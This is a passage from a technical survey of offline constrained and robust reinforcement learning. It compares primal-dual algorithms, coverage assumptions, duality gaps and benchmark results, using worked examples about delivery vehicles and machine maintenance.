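The absolute value is the difficulty, because an error in either direction loosens the bound. Suppose an intermediate policy drives fast on half its trips and slowly on the rest. A fast trip's cost could be anything between −1 and 1, so the policy's cost could be anything between −0.55 and 0.45. With a margin of 0.1, $B$ is 11. If the estimate is −0.1 and the truth is 0.3, the multiplier drops to zero while the policy is unsafe, and the multiplier term reaches $11\times0.3=3.3$. If the estimate is 0.1 and the truth is −0.3, the multiplier jumps to 11 and the term again reaches 3.3,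 this time because the policy gets credit for slack it does not need. Returns never exceed 1, so either error makes the bound useless for that round.

Such policies are hard to avoid. PDCA starts from the uniform policy, which drives fast a third of the time. Hong and colleagues say this step is why they require the data to cover all policies, and leave a weaker condition to future work.

### The conjecture

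Wei and colleagues based their conjecture on this difficulty and on a theorem in *When Are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022). Cui and Du proved that data covering only the equilibrium strategies are not enough to solve a two-player zero-sum game offline.

A game in which each player moves once shows why. The row player wants a high payoff and the column player wants a low one. The data contain two of the four combinations of moves.

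| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | not in the data |
| Bottom | not in the data | 0.5 |

If the missing payoffs are 1 for Top-Right and 0 for Bottom-Left, the equilibrium is Top-Left and the row player should choose Top. If they are 0 and 1, the equilibrium is Bottom-Right and the row player should choose Bottom. The data cover the equilibrium in both cases, but the row player cannot tell from them which case holds. Any mixture of Top and Bottom guarantees the row player at most 0.25, half the equilibrium value, in at least one of the two games.

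The theorem is correct, but it does not apply to this game. In the theorem's setting, the row player does not know how a good row fares against a column missing from the data. Here the column is a multiplier $\lambda$, and the payoff of $\pi^\star$ is $J_r(\pi^\star)-\lambda J_c(\pi^\star)$ for every $\lambda$. Data that cover $\pi^\star$ are enough to estimate $J_r(\pi^\star)$ and $J_c(\pi^\star)$, and therefore its payoff against every multiplier.

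There is also a way round the price term. PDCA needs a separate, accurate cost estimate because its critics measure differences from $\mu$ and do not give a usable total. Suppose that $g_k$ is instead the data-consistent critic that assigns $\pi_k$ the highest total cost, and that the price responds to this same figure, $h_k=(1-\gamma)\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}[g_k(s,\pi_k)]$. Jiang and Xie's identity then gives

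$$h_k-J_c(\pi^\star)=\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^\star}}\big[g_k(s,\pi_k)-g_k(s,\pi^\star)\big]+\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^\star}}\big[g_k-\mathcal T_c^{\pi_k}g_k\big].$$

Both averages on the right are over the states and actions that $\pi^\star$ visits. The no-regret oracle controls the first, and coverage of $\pi^\star$ controls the second. The same holds for a reward critic that assigns $\pi_k$ the lowest total return.

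The two sides thus play a game with pessimistic payoffs. There is no estimation error on the multiplier's side, because $h_k$ is itself the payoff. Overstating the cost of an unfamiliar policy does no harm, since the policy update uses the same overstated cost. The mixture nearly solves this game, and its true reward is at least as high as its reward in the game, while its true cost is no higher than its cost there. With realisable classes and a suitable measure of consistency, this argument needs data on $\pi^\star$ alone. Its weakness is that each round requires a computationally demanding search for the most pessimistic consistent critic.

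### Charging for recorded costs

The published algorithms work under partial coverage by using the linear programme over occupancy measures instead. In that programme, the Lagrange multiplier applies to the cost of the chosen measure rather than the cost of the current policy.

Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, did this for problems in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in $d$ known features. Let $x(s,a)$ be the feature vector. In place of an occupancy measure, the algorithm keeps a weighted average of recorded features,

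$$v=\frac1N\sum_i b_i\,x(s_i,a_i),$$

with every $|b_i|$ at most a known bound $C^\star$ on the density ratio of $\pi^\star$. The cost of $v$ is $\frac1N\sum_ib_ic_i$, a weighted average of costs in the dataset. The price depends on the sign of this number, which the algorithm can compute without evaluating any policy.

A third player, a linear critic, penalises any mismatch between $v$ and the features that the policy would actually visit. This prevents an unsafe policy from looking safe because of a cheap $v$. Coverage enters the proof only once, to show that some permitted $v$ comes close to the average features of $\pi^\star$. Choosing $b_i=d^{\pi^\star}(s_i,a_i)/\mu(s_i,a_i)$ does so, with an error of order $C^\star\sqrt{\log(d/\delta)/N}$. Up to logarithms, the algorithm needs

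$$\frac{(C^\star)^2d^3V_{\max}^2}{\kappa^2\epsilon^2}$$

records to come within $\epsilon$ of the best safe reward and of the cost limit. It was the first computationally efficient algorithm to achieve the $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate in linear MDPs with partial coverage, even without constraints. An earlier method needed $\epsilon^{-4}$ because it ran one loop inside another and used fresh data for each step.

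This result is from the same year as the conjecture and contradicts it for linear MDPs. So does *Safe and Efficient: A Primal-Dual Method for Offline Convex CMDPs under Partial Data Coverage* (Zhang, Peng, Wei and Liu, 2024), as its title indicates. Three of its four authors also wrote the WSAC paper, and both papers appeared at the same conference. According to Ko and colleagues, the method requires an extra function class and knowledge of the data distribution.

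### PDOCRL

Ko and colleagues removed both requirements in PDOCRL, first released in 2025 and revised in May 2026. It works with general function classes. With weights $\tau(s,a)$ from a class $\Omega$ and a single critic $f$ for the combined reward $r-\lambda c$, its payoff is

$$\Gamma(\tau,\pi;f,\lambda)=(1-\gamma)\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}[f(s,\pi)]+\mathbb E_\mu\big[\tau(s,a)\big(r-\lambda c+\gamma f(s',\pi)-f(s,a)\big)\big].$$

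The policy and the weights maximise $\Gamma$, and the critic and the price minimise it. $\Gamma=G(\pi,\lambda)$ holds for every critic if $\tau$ is the true density ratio of $\pi$, and for every set of weights if $f$ is the true value function of $\pi$ for the combined reward. The leading side can therefore secure the value of $\pi^\star$ by choosing $\pi^\star$ and its density ratio, and the critic can always bring the payoff down to the current policy's true value.

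The multiplier $\lambda$ appears only in the term $-\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[\tau c]$, so it again depends on a weighted average of recorded costs. This average is easy to estimate when the weights $\tau$ are bounded, even if the current policy mostly visits states with no data.

Making the policy a separate variable also avoids a problem with extracting it afterwards. Earlier linear-programming methods such as COptiDICE learn the weights first, then extract a policy by imitating the recorded actions in proportion to their weights. Ko and colleagues construct a one-step example with two states, only one of which offers any reward, and two candidate policies, with returns of 1/2 and 1/14. When the data distribution is known, extraction finds the better policy. With a finite sample, it picks the worse one at least a quarter of the time, however large the sample. In the state without rewards,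 the learned weights are larger for the action that the better policy usually avoids. This nearly cancels that policy's advantage in the other state, so random variation in the sample determines which policy is picked.

PDOCRL's guarantee is that its mixture comes within $\epsilon$ of both the best safe reward and the cost limit, where

$$\epsilon=O\!\left(C^\star\Big(\frac1\kappa+V_{\max}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{N}}\right).$$

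With $\gamma=0.99$, $C^\star=10$, $\kappa=0.1$, $\Lambda=20$ and the hidden constant set to 1, bringing $\epsilon$ down to 0.1 takes 2.4 billion records.

### Spurious saddle points

A saddle point solves the original problem when each side can choose any function, but it may not when the function classes are restricted, even if those classes contain the optimal policy, its occupancy measure and the optimal value functions. Ko and colleagues prove this with a small example, given here with the rewards halved.

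A vehicle starts at a junction, with $\gamma=1/2$. The main road earns 0.5 per step from the next step onwards. The side road leads to a second junction, where turning left earns 1 per step for ever and turning right earns nothing. The return is 0.25 for the main road, 0.25 for the side road followed by a left turn, and zero for the side road followed by a right turn.

Suppose the class of occupancy measures contains only that of the main road, and the critic class contains only the optimal value function and larger multiples of it. Consider the policy that takes the side road and turns right. The optimal value function assigns the side road a value of 0.5, because the optimal action afterwards is to turn left. The Bellman errors that could reveal the mistake have zero weight, because the occupancy measure covers only the main road. The policy therefore has a payoff of $(1-\gamma)\times0.5=0.25$,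 the same as the optimal policy. No critic in the class lowers this payoff and no policy raises it, so the worst policy in the example is part of a saddle point, and the cost constraint plays no role in this result.

The remedy is to let the critic class contain the value function of the bad policy too. The follower can then choose it, which assigns zero to the side road, and the payoff falls to zero. In general, Ko and colleagues require the class to contain

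$$Q_r^\pi\quad\text{and}\quad Q_r^\pi-BQ_c^\pi\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi.$$

These two functions are enough because the value function at any Lagrange multiplier between 0 and $B$ is a weighted average of them, and the payoff is linear in the critic. If this condition and Slater's condition both hold, every saddle point contains an optimal safe policy.

PDOCRL thus needs good data on only one policy, but its critic class must be able to represent the value of every policy accurately. ATAC, A-Crab and WSAC have a similar requirement. Ko and colleagues leave open whether an iterative method can work under weaker assumptions.

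### What counts as tractable

Ko and colleagues also criticise WSAC and PDCA because fitting either method's critic means minimising an objective that contains a maximum over weights, which they call intractable for general classes. Wei and colleagues describe WSAC as "very computationally efficient and tractable" because it has no inner loop for the Lagrange multiplier and no separate routine for evaluating policies. WSAC does have fewer loops than PDCA, but its individual steps are still harder to compute than PDOCRL's.

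In PDOCRL, the weights are a player that takes one small gradient step per round, so no round contains a nested optimisation problem. The policy follows a no-regret rule, and the critic and the Lagrange multiplier each minimise a linear function. Ko and colleagues call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it makes only a polynomial number of calls to standard routines like these.

The word "intractable" overstates the gap. For fixed weights, the quantity inside WSAC's penalty is linear in the critic apart from a constant. If averages of critics are acceptable, one could therefore approximate each critic fit by alternating between weights and critic, using the same kind of routine as PDOCRL, though this would add a loop to every round. PDCA's experiments avoid the maximum by allowing any weight between 0 and a constant, which gives a simple formula. For neural networks, even minimising a linear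 function of the critic's output is a nonconvex problem, so PDOCRL's efficiency also depends on a routine that nobody can guarantee will work.

### Benchmark results

Hong et al. and Ko et al. both used tasks from the Bullet Safety Gym, in which simulated robots circle an area or run along an avenue. Each result is an average over three cost limits and three training runs. The table gives reward first, then cost relative to the limit. CPQ, the earlier method that penalises value estimates, scored the same in both papers up to rounding.

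| Task | PDCA | PDOCRL | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.63, 2.29 | 0.61, 0.21 | 0.64, 0.76 |
| BallRun | 0.55, 3.38 | 0.48, 0.86 | 0.22, 1.27 |
| CarCircle | 0.22, 2.42 | 0.63, 0.11 | 0.71, 0.33 |
| AntCircle | 0.22, 3.53 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| AntRun | 0.28, 0.93 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.02 |

PDCA exceeded the cost limit on four of these five tasks, usually with a cost more than twice the limit. PDOCRL's average cost was within the limit on all five and on three other tasks, and none of the seven methods it was compared with stayed within the limit on all eight. But PDOCRL also had the lowest average reward of the eight methods, 0.30. Imitating only the safe trajectories earned 0.52, with an average cost of 0.82. PDOCRL earned almost no reward on the two ant tasks and −0.26 on DroneCircle, so it stayed within the limit partly by learning policies that barely perform the task.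 Costs also varied widely between runs. On DroneRun the average was 0.84 with a standard deviation of 1.01, so some runs probably exceeded the limit.

An ablation supports optimising the policy directly. A version that learned weights and then extracted a policy had an average reward of −0.22 and a cost of 1.96. That version did better on AntRun, with a reward of 0.21 and a cost near zero.

### Prices around an existing learner, and no price at all

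O3SRL, the method of Chemingui and colleagues (2025), returns to the simpler design of 2019. An online optimisation rule sets the multiplier $\lambda$, and an existing offline learner finds a policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$. The guarantee assumes a given accuracy for the offline learner, so the coverage requirement depends on which learner is used. A pessimistic learner helps with the policy term, because for each $\lambda$ it only has to do about as well as $\pi^\star$. The multiplier term still requires some usable information about the cost of each new policy.

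LexiSafe (2026) ranks safety above reward instead of weighting the two with a multiplier. How much reward this gives up depends on how the safety goal is defined. If the goal is to minimise cost, the delivery vehicle always drives slowly and gets a reward of 0.50. If the goal is only to keep cost within the limit, the vehicle can drive at medium speed on 20% of trips and get 0.56, the same as with the right multiplier. Ranking safety first removes the risk of choosing a bad multiplier, but it doesn't protect against a cost critic that wrongly rates fast trips as safe. An offline version therefore needs pessimism about cost as much as a primal-dual method does.

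The table compares the methods that have a stated guarantee. "Nearly" allows for errors that shrink with more data and more rounds.

| Method | Adversary | Policies the data must cover | Main work in each round | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le, Voloshin and Yue | Price | All, including policies that switch at every step | Fitted Q-iteration | Nearly the best safe reward, nearly within the limit |
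| PDCA | Price and two critics | All candidates | Two min-max critic fits and a cost evaluation | Nearly the best safe reward, nearly within the limit |
| WSAC | Two critics, with a fixed penalty | The reference policy | Two min-max critic fits | Nearly the reference policy's reward and cost, or better |
| Hong and Tewari | Price and a linear critic | The best safe policy | Gradient and linear steps | Nearly the best safe reward, nearly within the limit, in linear MDPs |
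| PDOCRL | Price and one critic | The best safe policy | Calls to standard routines | Nearly the best safe reward, nearly within the limit |
| O3SRL | Price | Depends on the offline learner | Training by the offline learner | Nearly optimal if the learner is |

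## 2020 to 2026: worst-case dynamics instead of worst-case critics

The methods described so far guard against errors in a policy's estimated values but assume the policy will run in the environment that produced the data. That assumption fails when roads freeze, machines wear out or a simulator differs from the real system. Robust reinforcement learning allows for such changes by letting an adversary choose the dynamics (the transition probabilities) from a specified set. Around 2020, researchers began adding cost limits to this approach.

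### Robust constrained MDPs

Let $\mathcal P$ be the uncertainty set, and let $J_r(\pi,P)$ and $J_c(\pi,P)$ be the returns of $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $P$. A robust constrained MDP is the problem

$$\max_\pi R(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ C(\pi)\le0,\qquad R(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P),\quad C(\pi)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P).$$

The policy must stay within the cost limit under every member of the set, and its score is the lowest reward it gets under any of them. As before, the policy is the leader and the adversary responds to it.

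The shape of $\mathcal P$ determines whether $R$ and $C$ can be computed. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities for each state and action independently, so dynamic programming can find the worst case one state at a time. But this independence also makes the policy more cautious. Suppose a route crosses ten bridges, of which at most one is icy on any day. A rectangular set that allows ice on each bridge must also allow ice on all ten at once.

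*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two looser structures. In an $s$-rectangular set, the adversary chooses independently across states but jointly for all the actions in a state. In an $r$-rectangular set, every transition distribution is a weighted average of $r$ shared distributions, and the adversary chooses each shared distribution independently. Neither type contains the other. If $\mathcal P$ has no structure, even approximating the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard.

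The textbook *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relates the $(s,a)$-rectangular problem to a game of perfect information, in which the adversary sees each action before replying, and the $s$-rectangular problem to a game in which both players move simultaneously in each state.

### How this adversary differs from a critic

| | Data-consistent critic | Data-consistent model, as in ARMOR | Robust constrained MDP |
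|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary varies | Estimated values | Transitions and rewards | Usually transitions only |
| Source of the set | Fit to the dataset | Fit to the dataset | A designer's choice of nominal model and radius |
| Effect of more data | Narrows the set where the data reach | Narrows the set where the data reach | None, unless the designer revises the set |
| Environment in the guarantee | The one that produced the data | The one that produced the data | Every one in the set |

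With a million records of summer driving, the critics consistent with the data agree closely about the recorded actions in summer, and a pessimistic learner's guarantee applies to summer driving. A designer who expects ice has to add icy roads to the set of possible dynamics by hand, and more summer data will not rule them out. The robust policy gives up some reward in summer for a guarantee in winter, which holds only if the real winter conditions are in the set.

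### A duality gap in two states

Lagrangian methods for ordinary constrained problems rely on a zero duality gap, which means the optimal value is the same whether the policy or the Lagrange multiplier is chosen first. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-state robust problem with a positive gap in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

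One can picture their example as a machine that is either working or in maintenance. It earns 1 for each step of work and nothing in maintenance, which lasts one step. At each working step the policy requests maintenance with probability $x$. A request succeeds with probability $q$, which lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. With $\gamma=0.5$, the discounted shares of time spent working and in maintenance are

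$$\frac{1}{1+0.5xq}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.5xq}{1+0.5xq}.$$

Safety requires a maintenance share of at least 0.05. The worst case is $q=0.75$ for reward, because the machine then stops working most often, and $q=0.25$ for maintenance.

| Probability of a request | Worst-case working share | Worst-case maintenance share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.421 | 0.864 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.111 |

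The best safe policy is in the middle row, so the value of the original problem is 0.864. In the dual problem, the penalty for missing maintenance is set before the policy is chosen. At the best penalty, $\lambda\approx2.45$ per unit, never requesting maintenance and always requesting it both score 0.877, while the best safe policy scores 0.864. The gap is about 0.014, and a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at this penalty either breaks the limit or requests maintenance far too often.

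Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, 21/22, for a requirement that no policy can meet. In their unscaled returns, they require a maintenance value of 1, but the highest achievable worst-case value is 2/9. The numbers above come from their formulas with a requirement of 0.1, which is 0.05 after scaling.

The gap arises because reward and maintenance have different worst-case dynamics. If $q$ were known, the two shares would add up to 1, so all policies would lie on a straight line and the gap would vanish. With $q$ uncertain, the middle policy lies below the line between the other two. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) explains the general difficulty. In an ordinary constrained problem, $r-\lambda c$ acts as a single reward averaged over one occupancy measure. In a robust problem,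 reward and cost can each have their own worst-case occupancy measure, so the usual proof no longer applies.

The counterexample concerns stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities throughout. Suppose the operator instead draws one policy at the start of each run, "always request" with probability 45% and "never request" with probability 55%. This mixture has a worst-case working share of 0.877 and a worst-case maintenance share of 0.05, so it closes the gap. Mixing helps in general because the worst case of an average is never worse than the average of the worst cases. In an ordinary constrained problem, every mixture has the same occupancy as some stationary policy, but here no single stationary policy matches the mixture for both values of $q$. Ma and colleagues mention an earlier proof of strong duality over a different space of policies. They also say that a gap does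 not rule out convergence of primal-dual methods.

A mixture may satisfy the owner of a thousand machines, but it is less attractive to someone with only one, since that machine would have a 55% chance of never receiving maintenance.

### Two critics, two environments

The two-follower game for reward and cost has a similar mismatch, because its critics need not describe the same environment. Suppose the data contain no trips along a detour. It might lead into a traffic jam, with reward 0 and no cost above the limit, or onto a fast road, with reward 0.9 and a cost that exceeds the limit by 0.5. The reward critic uses the jam's reward and the cost critic uses the fast road's cost, so with $\lambda=1$ the detour scores $0-0.5=-0.5$. A single adversary restricted to one environment could lower the score only to 0, since the jam scores 0 and the fast road scores $0.9-0.5=0.4$.

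This extra caution affects only policies that break the limit in some plausible environment. If a policy is safe in all of them, the penalty is always zero, and one adversary does as much damage as two. A learner that insists on safety in every plausible environment would reject the detour anyway. The mismatch matters more when $\lambda$ is small and the learner is willing to accept some risk for more reward.

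### The epigraph form

A positive gap is one obstacle to Lagrangian methods. In 2024, Kitamura and colleagues found another that can occur even when the gap is zero. If a change of policy would improve reward under one set of dynamics but raise cost under another, the two gradients can cancel, which stops gradient updates at a poor policy. Kitamura and colleagues construct problems with only two possible environments in which the policy where updates stop is worse than the best policy by at least $3\gamma/16$ of the scaled return, or 0.17 at $\gamma=0.9$.

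Their remedy avoids adding the gradients. For a target reward $t$, one asks whether some policy reaches the target and stays within the limit:

$$\min_\pi\max\{\,t-R(\pi),\;C(\pi)\,\}\le0.$$

In this epigraph form, the value of the original problem is the largest $t$ for which the answer is yes. An outer loop finds $t$ by bisection, and an inner loop tests each target with policy gradients, at each step improving whichever of reward or cost falls further short. For the machine, the targets 0.5 and 0.75 pass, 0.875 fails and 0.8125 passes. Ten tests locate the value, 0.864, to within 0.001.

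The reformulation is exact, but the guarantee for the algorithm was wrong. The 2024 paper stated that the method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ evaluations of worst-case returns, but it now opens with an erratum withdrawing this result. The proof had replaced a set of gradients with the set of all their weighted averages inside a min-max problem, which can change the answer. For example, if one player picks $y$ from $\{-1,1\}$ to minimise $xy$ and the other then picks $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ to maximise it, the value is 1. Allowing weighted averages of $-1$ and $1$ lets the first player pick $y=0$, which lowers the value to 0.

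Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2026 that the claim itself is false, using an example with three states, two actions and two possible environments. One policy in the example has about five times the worst-case cost of the best policy, yet every small change makes it worse. Gradient descent that starts there with a small enough step size stays near it.

They also prove that deciding whether a robust constrained MDP has any safe policy is NP-hard, even with an $(s,a)$-rectangular set. Without a cost limit, gradient descent finds a nearly optimal policy for such sets if every state has some chance of being the starting state. It succeeds whenever each policy has a unique worst-case environment, or a single worst-case value function that is at least as pessimistic as all the others at every state and action. This guarantee no longer holds with a cost limit, because the adversary can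 attack either of two objectives, and a step that improves one may worsen the other. For $s$-rectangular sets, the question remains open even without a cost limit.

The hardness result concerns the most difficult instances, so an algorithm may still work well on ordinary ones. But any efficient method with a guarantee for all robust constrained MDPs must have a weaker goal.

### RRPO

RRPO, the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, also works without a Lagrange multiplier. It keeps a target equal to the best reward recorded so far, and each round falls into one of three cases:

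- If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a tolerance $\delta$, the algorithm takes a step to improve that constraint.
- If the constraints hold but the reward is more than $\delta$ below the target, it takes a step to improve the reward.
- If the policy passes both tests, the algorithm saves it and resets the target to its reward.

As printed, the third case leaves the policy unchanged, so the same case applies in the next round. The algorithm would then stay at the first policy that passes, whose reward could be low unless the initial target was already close to the best achievable. A reward step in the third case would fix this. CRPO, the non-robust algorithm that RRPO builds on, takes such a step whenever the constraints hold.

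Let $c$ be the largest total variation distance between the transition probabilities of any two environments in the set, for the same state and action. After $T$ rounds, the stated shortfall in worst-case reward and the stated constraint violation are both of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+c.$$

The theorem assumes accurate estimates of worst-case values and requires every policy to visit every state often enough under its worst-case dynamics. More computation does not reduce the second term. Ma and colleagues added that term after a discussion during review exposed an error in the original proof.

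This term makes the guarantee weak. Changing the transition probabilities by $c$ can change a scaled return by up to about $cV_{\max}$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=0.01$, this is already the whole range of returns. A policy that ignores the uncertainty also has an error of order $c$, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that CRPO should satisfy the same kind of bound. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer RRPO to a non-robust method.

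In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, an agent on a 4-by-6 grid can reach its goal by a short path near obstacles or a longer one that avoids them. The agent never slips during training but sometimes does in the test. The limit on discounted collisions and exits from the grid is 0.2. RRPO stayed safe under the changed dynamics, whereas CRPO could break the worst-case limit. They report a similar advantage for RRPO on a task in which a car must climb a hill.

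### One adversary with a rectified penalty

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) replaces the set of transition probabilities with a second decision-maker, the adversary, which follows its own policy $\bar\pi$. The next state depends on the agent's action, the adversary's action and random noise. For example, when a car merges into a busy lane, other drivers respond to what it does.

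They note that the adversary that does most damage to reward may differ from the one that does most damage to safety, which rules out the usual Lagrangian argument. Their substitute gives a single adversary a payoff with a rectified penalty:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}\Big(J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\big[J_c(\pi,\bar\pi)\big]_+\Big).$$

One adversary is enough here. If the policy is safe against every adversary, the penalty is always zero and the payoff is the worst-case reward. If some adversary can make the policy unsafe, a large $\lambda$ makes doing so the most damaging reply.

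The argument that bounded WSAC's extra cost also applies here. If some policy is safe against every adversary and has worst-case reward $R^\star$, the solution of the penalised problem has at least that worst-case reward, and its violation is at most $(1-R^\star)/\lambda$. In the machine example, where $R^\star=0.864$, the actual violation is 0.013 at $\lambda=5$ and 0.001 at $\lambda=100$. The penalised problem avoids the duality gap, but it is no easier to solve than the original one.

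The algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns online and keeps a set of dynamics models that fit the data so far. In each episode it chooses the agent's policy under favourable models, which encourages exploration, and the adversary's policy under unfavourable ones. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the average regret and violation per episode tend to zero under smoothness conditions and if the dynamics are easy enough to learn. However, their bounds contain a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the episode length and $C$ exceeds 1. With $C=2$ and $H=50$, this factor is about $10^{15}$.

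The theorem measures violation against the adversary the algorithm played, not against the worst possible one. The difference is small if the algorithm finds the most damaging adversary, but neural networks trained by gradient steps may not find it.

The experiments used two standard control tasks, with an adversary that disturbs the system at every step. On CartPole, RHC-UCRL came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost under the limit of 30. RH-UCRL, its predecessor without a constraint, earned slightly less reward and persistently exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000. On Pendulum, where the goal is to hold a pendulum upright, RH-UCRL earned more reward but was unsafe throughout the evaluation, while RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit. These results support the penalty, but the comparison included no other constrained method, so they do not show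 how RHC-UCRL compares with alternatives such as RRPO.

### Adversaries that keep the task solvable

Robust training often produces overly cautious policies, even without a cost limit. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a popular method from 2017, an adversary disturbs the environment during training, for example by applying extra forces or changing the friction. The adversary gains whatever the agent loses, so it has an incentive to create environments in which no policy could succeed, and the agent learns little from those.

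Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, changed the adversary's objective. If $\psi$ denotes the environment that the adversary creates, it maximises

$$-\alpha J_r(\pi,\psi)+(1-\alpha)V^*(\psi),$$

where $V^*(\psi)$ is the highest return that any policy could achieve there. The algorithm estimates this by training a separate agent. Suppose the choices are a clear road, an icy road and a blocked road:

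| Road | Current policy's return | Best possible return | Adversary's payoff, $\alpha=1$ | Adversary's payoff, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 |
| Icy | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| Blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\alpha=1$ the adversary blocks the road. At $\alpha=0.5$ its payoff is half the policy's regret, so it chooses ice, where the policy can improve most. As the policy improves on ice, the adversary must look for harder conditions that are still solvable.

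The game is no longer zero-sum, so the leader's total derivative has an implicit term, which Huang and colleagues include. They argue that the order of play is realistic because people train a policy first and then deploy it in uncertain conditions. They also point out that if the adversary always has a unique best response, the leader's Stackelberg return is at least as high as its return in any Nash equilibrium. In simulated robot control and highway merging, their method trained more stably than existing ones and performed better when test conditions changed.

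An adversary that ignores unsolvable environments can be the wrong choice for safety. A vehicle on a blocked road can't make its delivery, but it still has to stop without hitting anything. Setting $\alpha<1$ also removes the guarantee that the policy's worst-case return is as high as possible.

### A world model as follower

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, brought worst-case dynamics back to fixed datasets. Their algorithm, ROMBRL, first fits a model $\bar P$ of transitions and rewards to the data. From the models whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\bar P$ on the data is at most $\epsilon$, the follower then picks the one that gives the policy the lowest return. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another.

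If the true environment is in this set, the shortfall against any comparison policy $\pi$ is of order

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{C^\pi_{\rm model}}\,\sqrt{\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Phi|/\delta)}{N}}}.$$

Here $|\Phi|$ is the number of models in the set, and $C^\pi_{\rm model}$ compares a model's squared error on the states and actions $\pi$ visits with its squared error on the data, so the data only needs to cover the comparison policy $\pi$. If $\epsilon$ shrinks quickly enough with more data, the bound shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many records. ARMOR's bound for its relative objective shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$.

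The theorem applies to the environment that produced the data, while the experiments test a changed one. Chen and colleagues find that $\epsilon$ should increase with the size of the disturbance expected in deployment, but a larger $\epsilon$ weakens the theorem's bound.

ROMBRL follows the leader's total derivative, and its main novelty is to account for changes in the multiplier that enforces the limit $\epsilon$. In one ablation, on data from a walking robot, ordinary alternating updates scored lowest, a total derivative that treated the multiplier as fixed scored slightly higher, and the full version scored much higher. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy's updates must account for how the boundary of the set affects the model's response.

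That explanation cannot hold once the follower has finished optimising. The limit $\epsilon$ does not depend on the policy, so the exact problem is an ordinary max-min problem over a fixed set, where the implicit term is zero. Any benefit must come from times when the model lags behind the policy, or from the algorithm's approximations. Both are plausible, since the model takes only small steps, but one dataset isn't enough to tell them apart.

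In the main tests, Chen and colleagues added random noise to each state change, with a standard deviation of 5% of that change. The table gives average scores over nine locomotion datasets. RAMBO also trains an adversarial model but uses alternating updates. RORL is a robust model-free method, and MOBILE and EDAC are strong standard methods.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
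| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL did no worse with the noise than without it. The drops for the other methods are harder to interpret, because their noise-free scores come from a public repository and some of their scores with noise varied greatly between the three training runs. On one hopping dataset, MOBILE averaged 79.6 with a standard deviation of 45.5, which suggests a run failed outright. The noise was random, not adversarial, so the test provides little evidence about the worst case.

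ROMBRL also had the lowest average error on three simulated tasks of controlling plasma in a fusion reactor, 47.1 compared with 68.3 for CQL, the next best. None of these tasks had a cost limit.

### Pessimism as robustness

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) state precisely how pessimistic offline methods relate to robust MDPs, distinguishing three cases.

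The first covers methods without a model that consider only recorded actions when they update a value:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'\text{ recorded at }s'}Q(s',a').$$

Ni and colleagues prove that the result solves a robust MDP with a particular uncertainty set. For recorded state-action pairs, the environment must match the frequencies in the data. For all other pairs, the reward can be anything in its range, and the next state is an artificial one that the agent can never leave. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the adversary sets the reward for every unrecorded pair to 0, so each unrecorded action is worth 0. Dropping these actions therefore doesn't change the maximum in the robust Bellman equation, which leaves exactly the update above.

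In the second case the set contains every model within a certain average distance of the fitted one, as in ROMBRL and RAMBO.

The third case covers methods that subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward. These correspond to a soft robust MDP, in which the adversary may choose any dynamics but pays $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the true ones. If $V$ is the value of the next state, the adversary's best choice gives

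$$-\alpha\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-V/\alpha}\big]\approx\mathbb E[V]-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{2\alpha}.$$

If the next state is worth 8 or 10 with equal probability, the average is 9. At $\alpha=1$ the adversary lowers it to 8.57, and the approximation gives 8.5. This correspondence is looser than the first because the variance in the formula comes from randomness in the environment, while practical methods usually penalise disagreement among fitted models, which reflects a lack of data.

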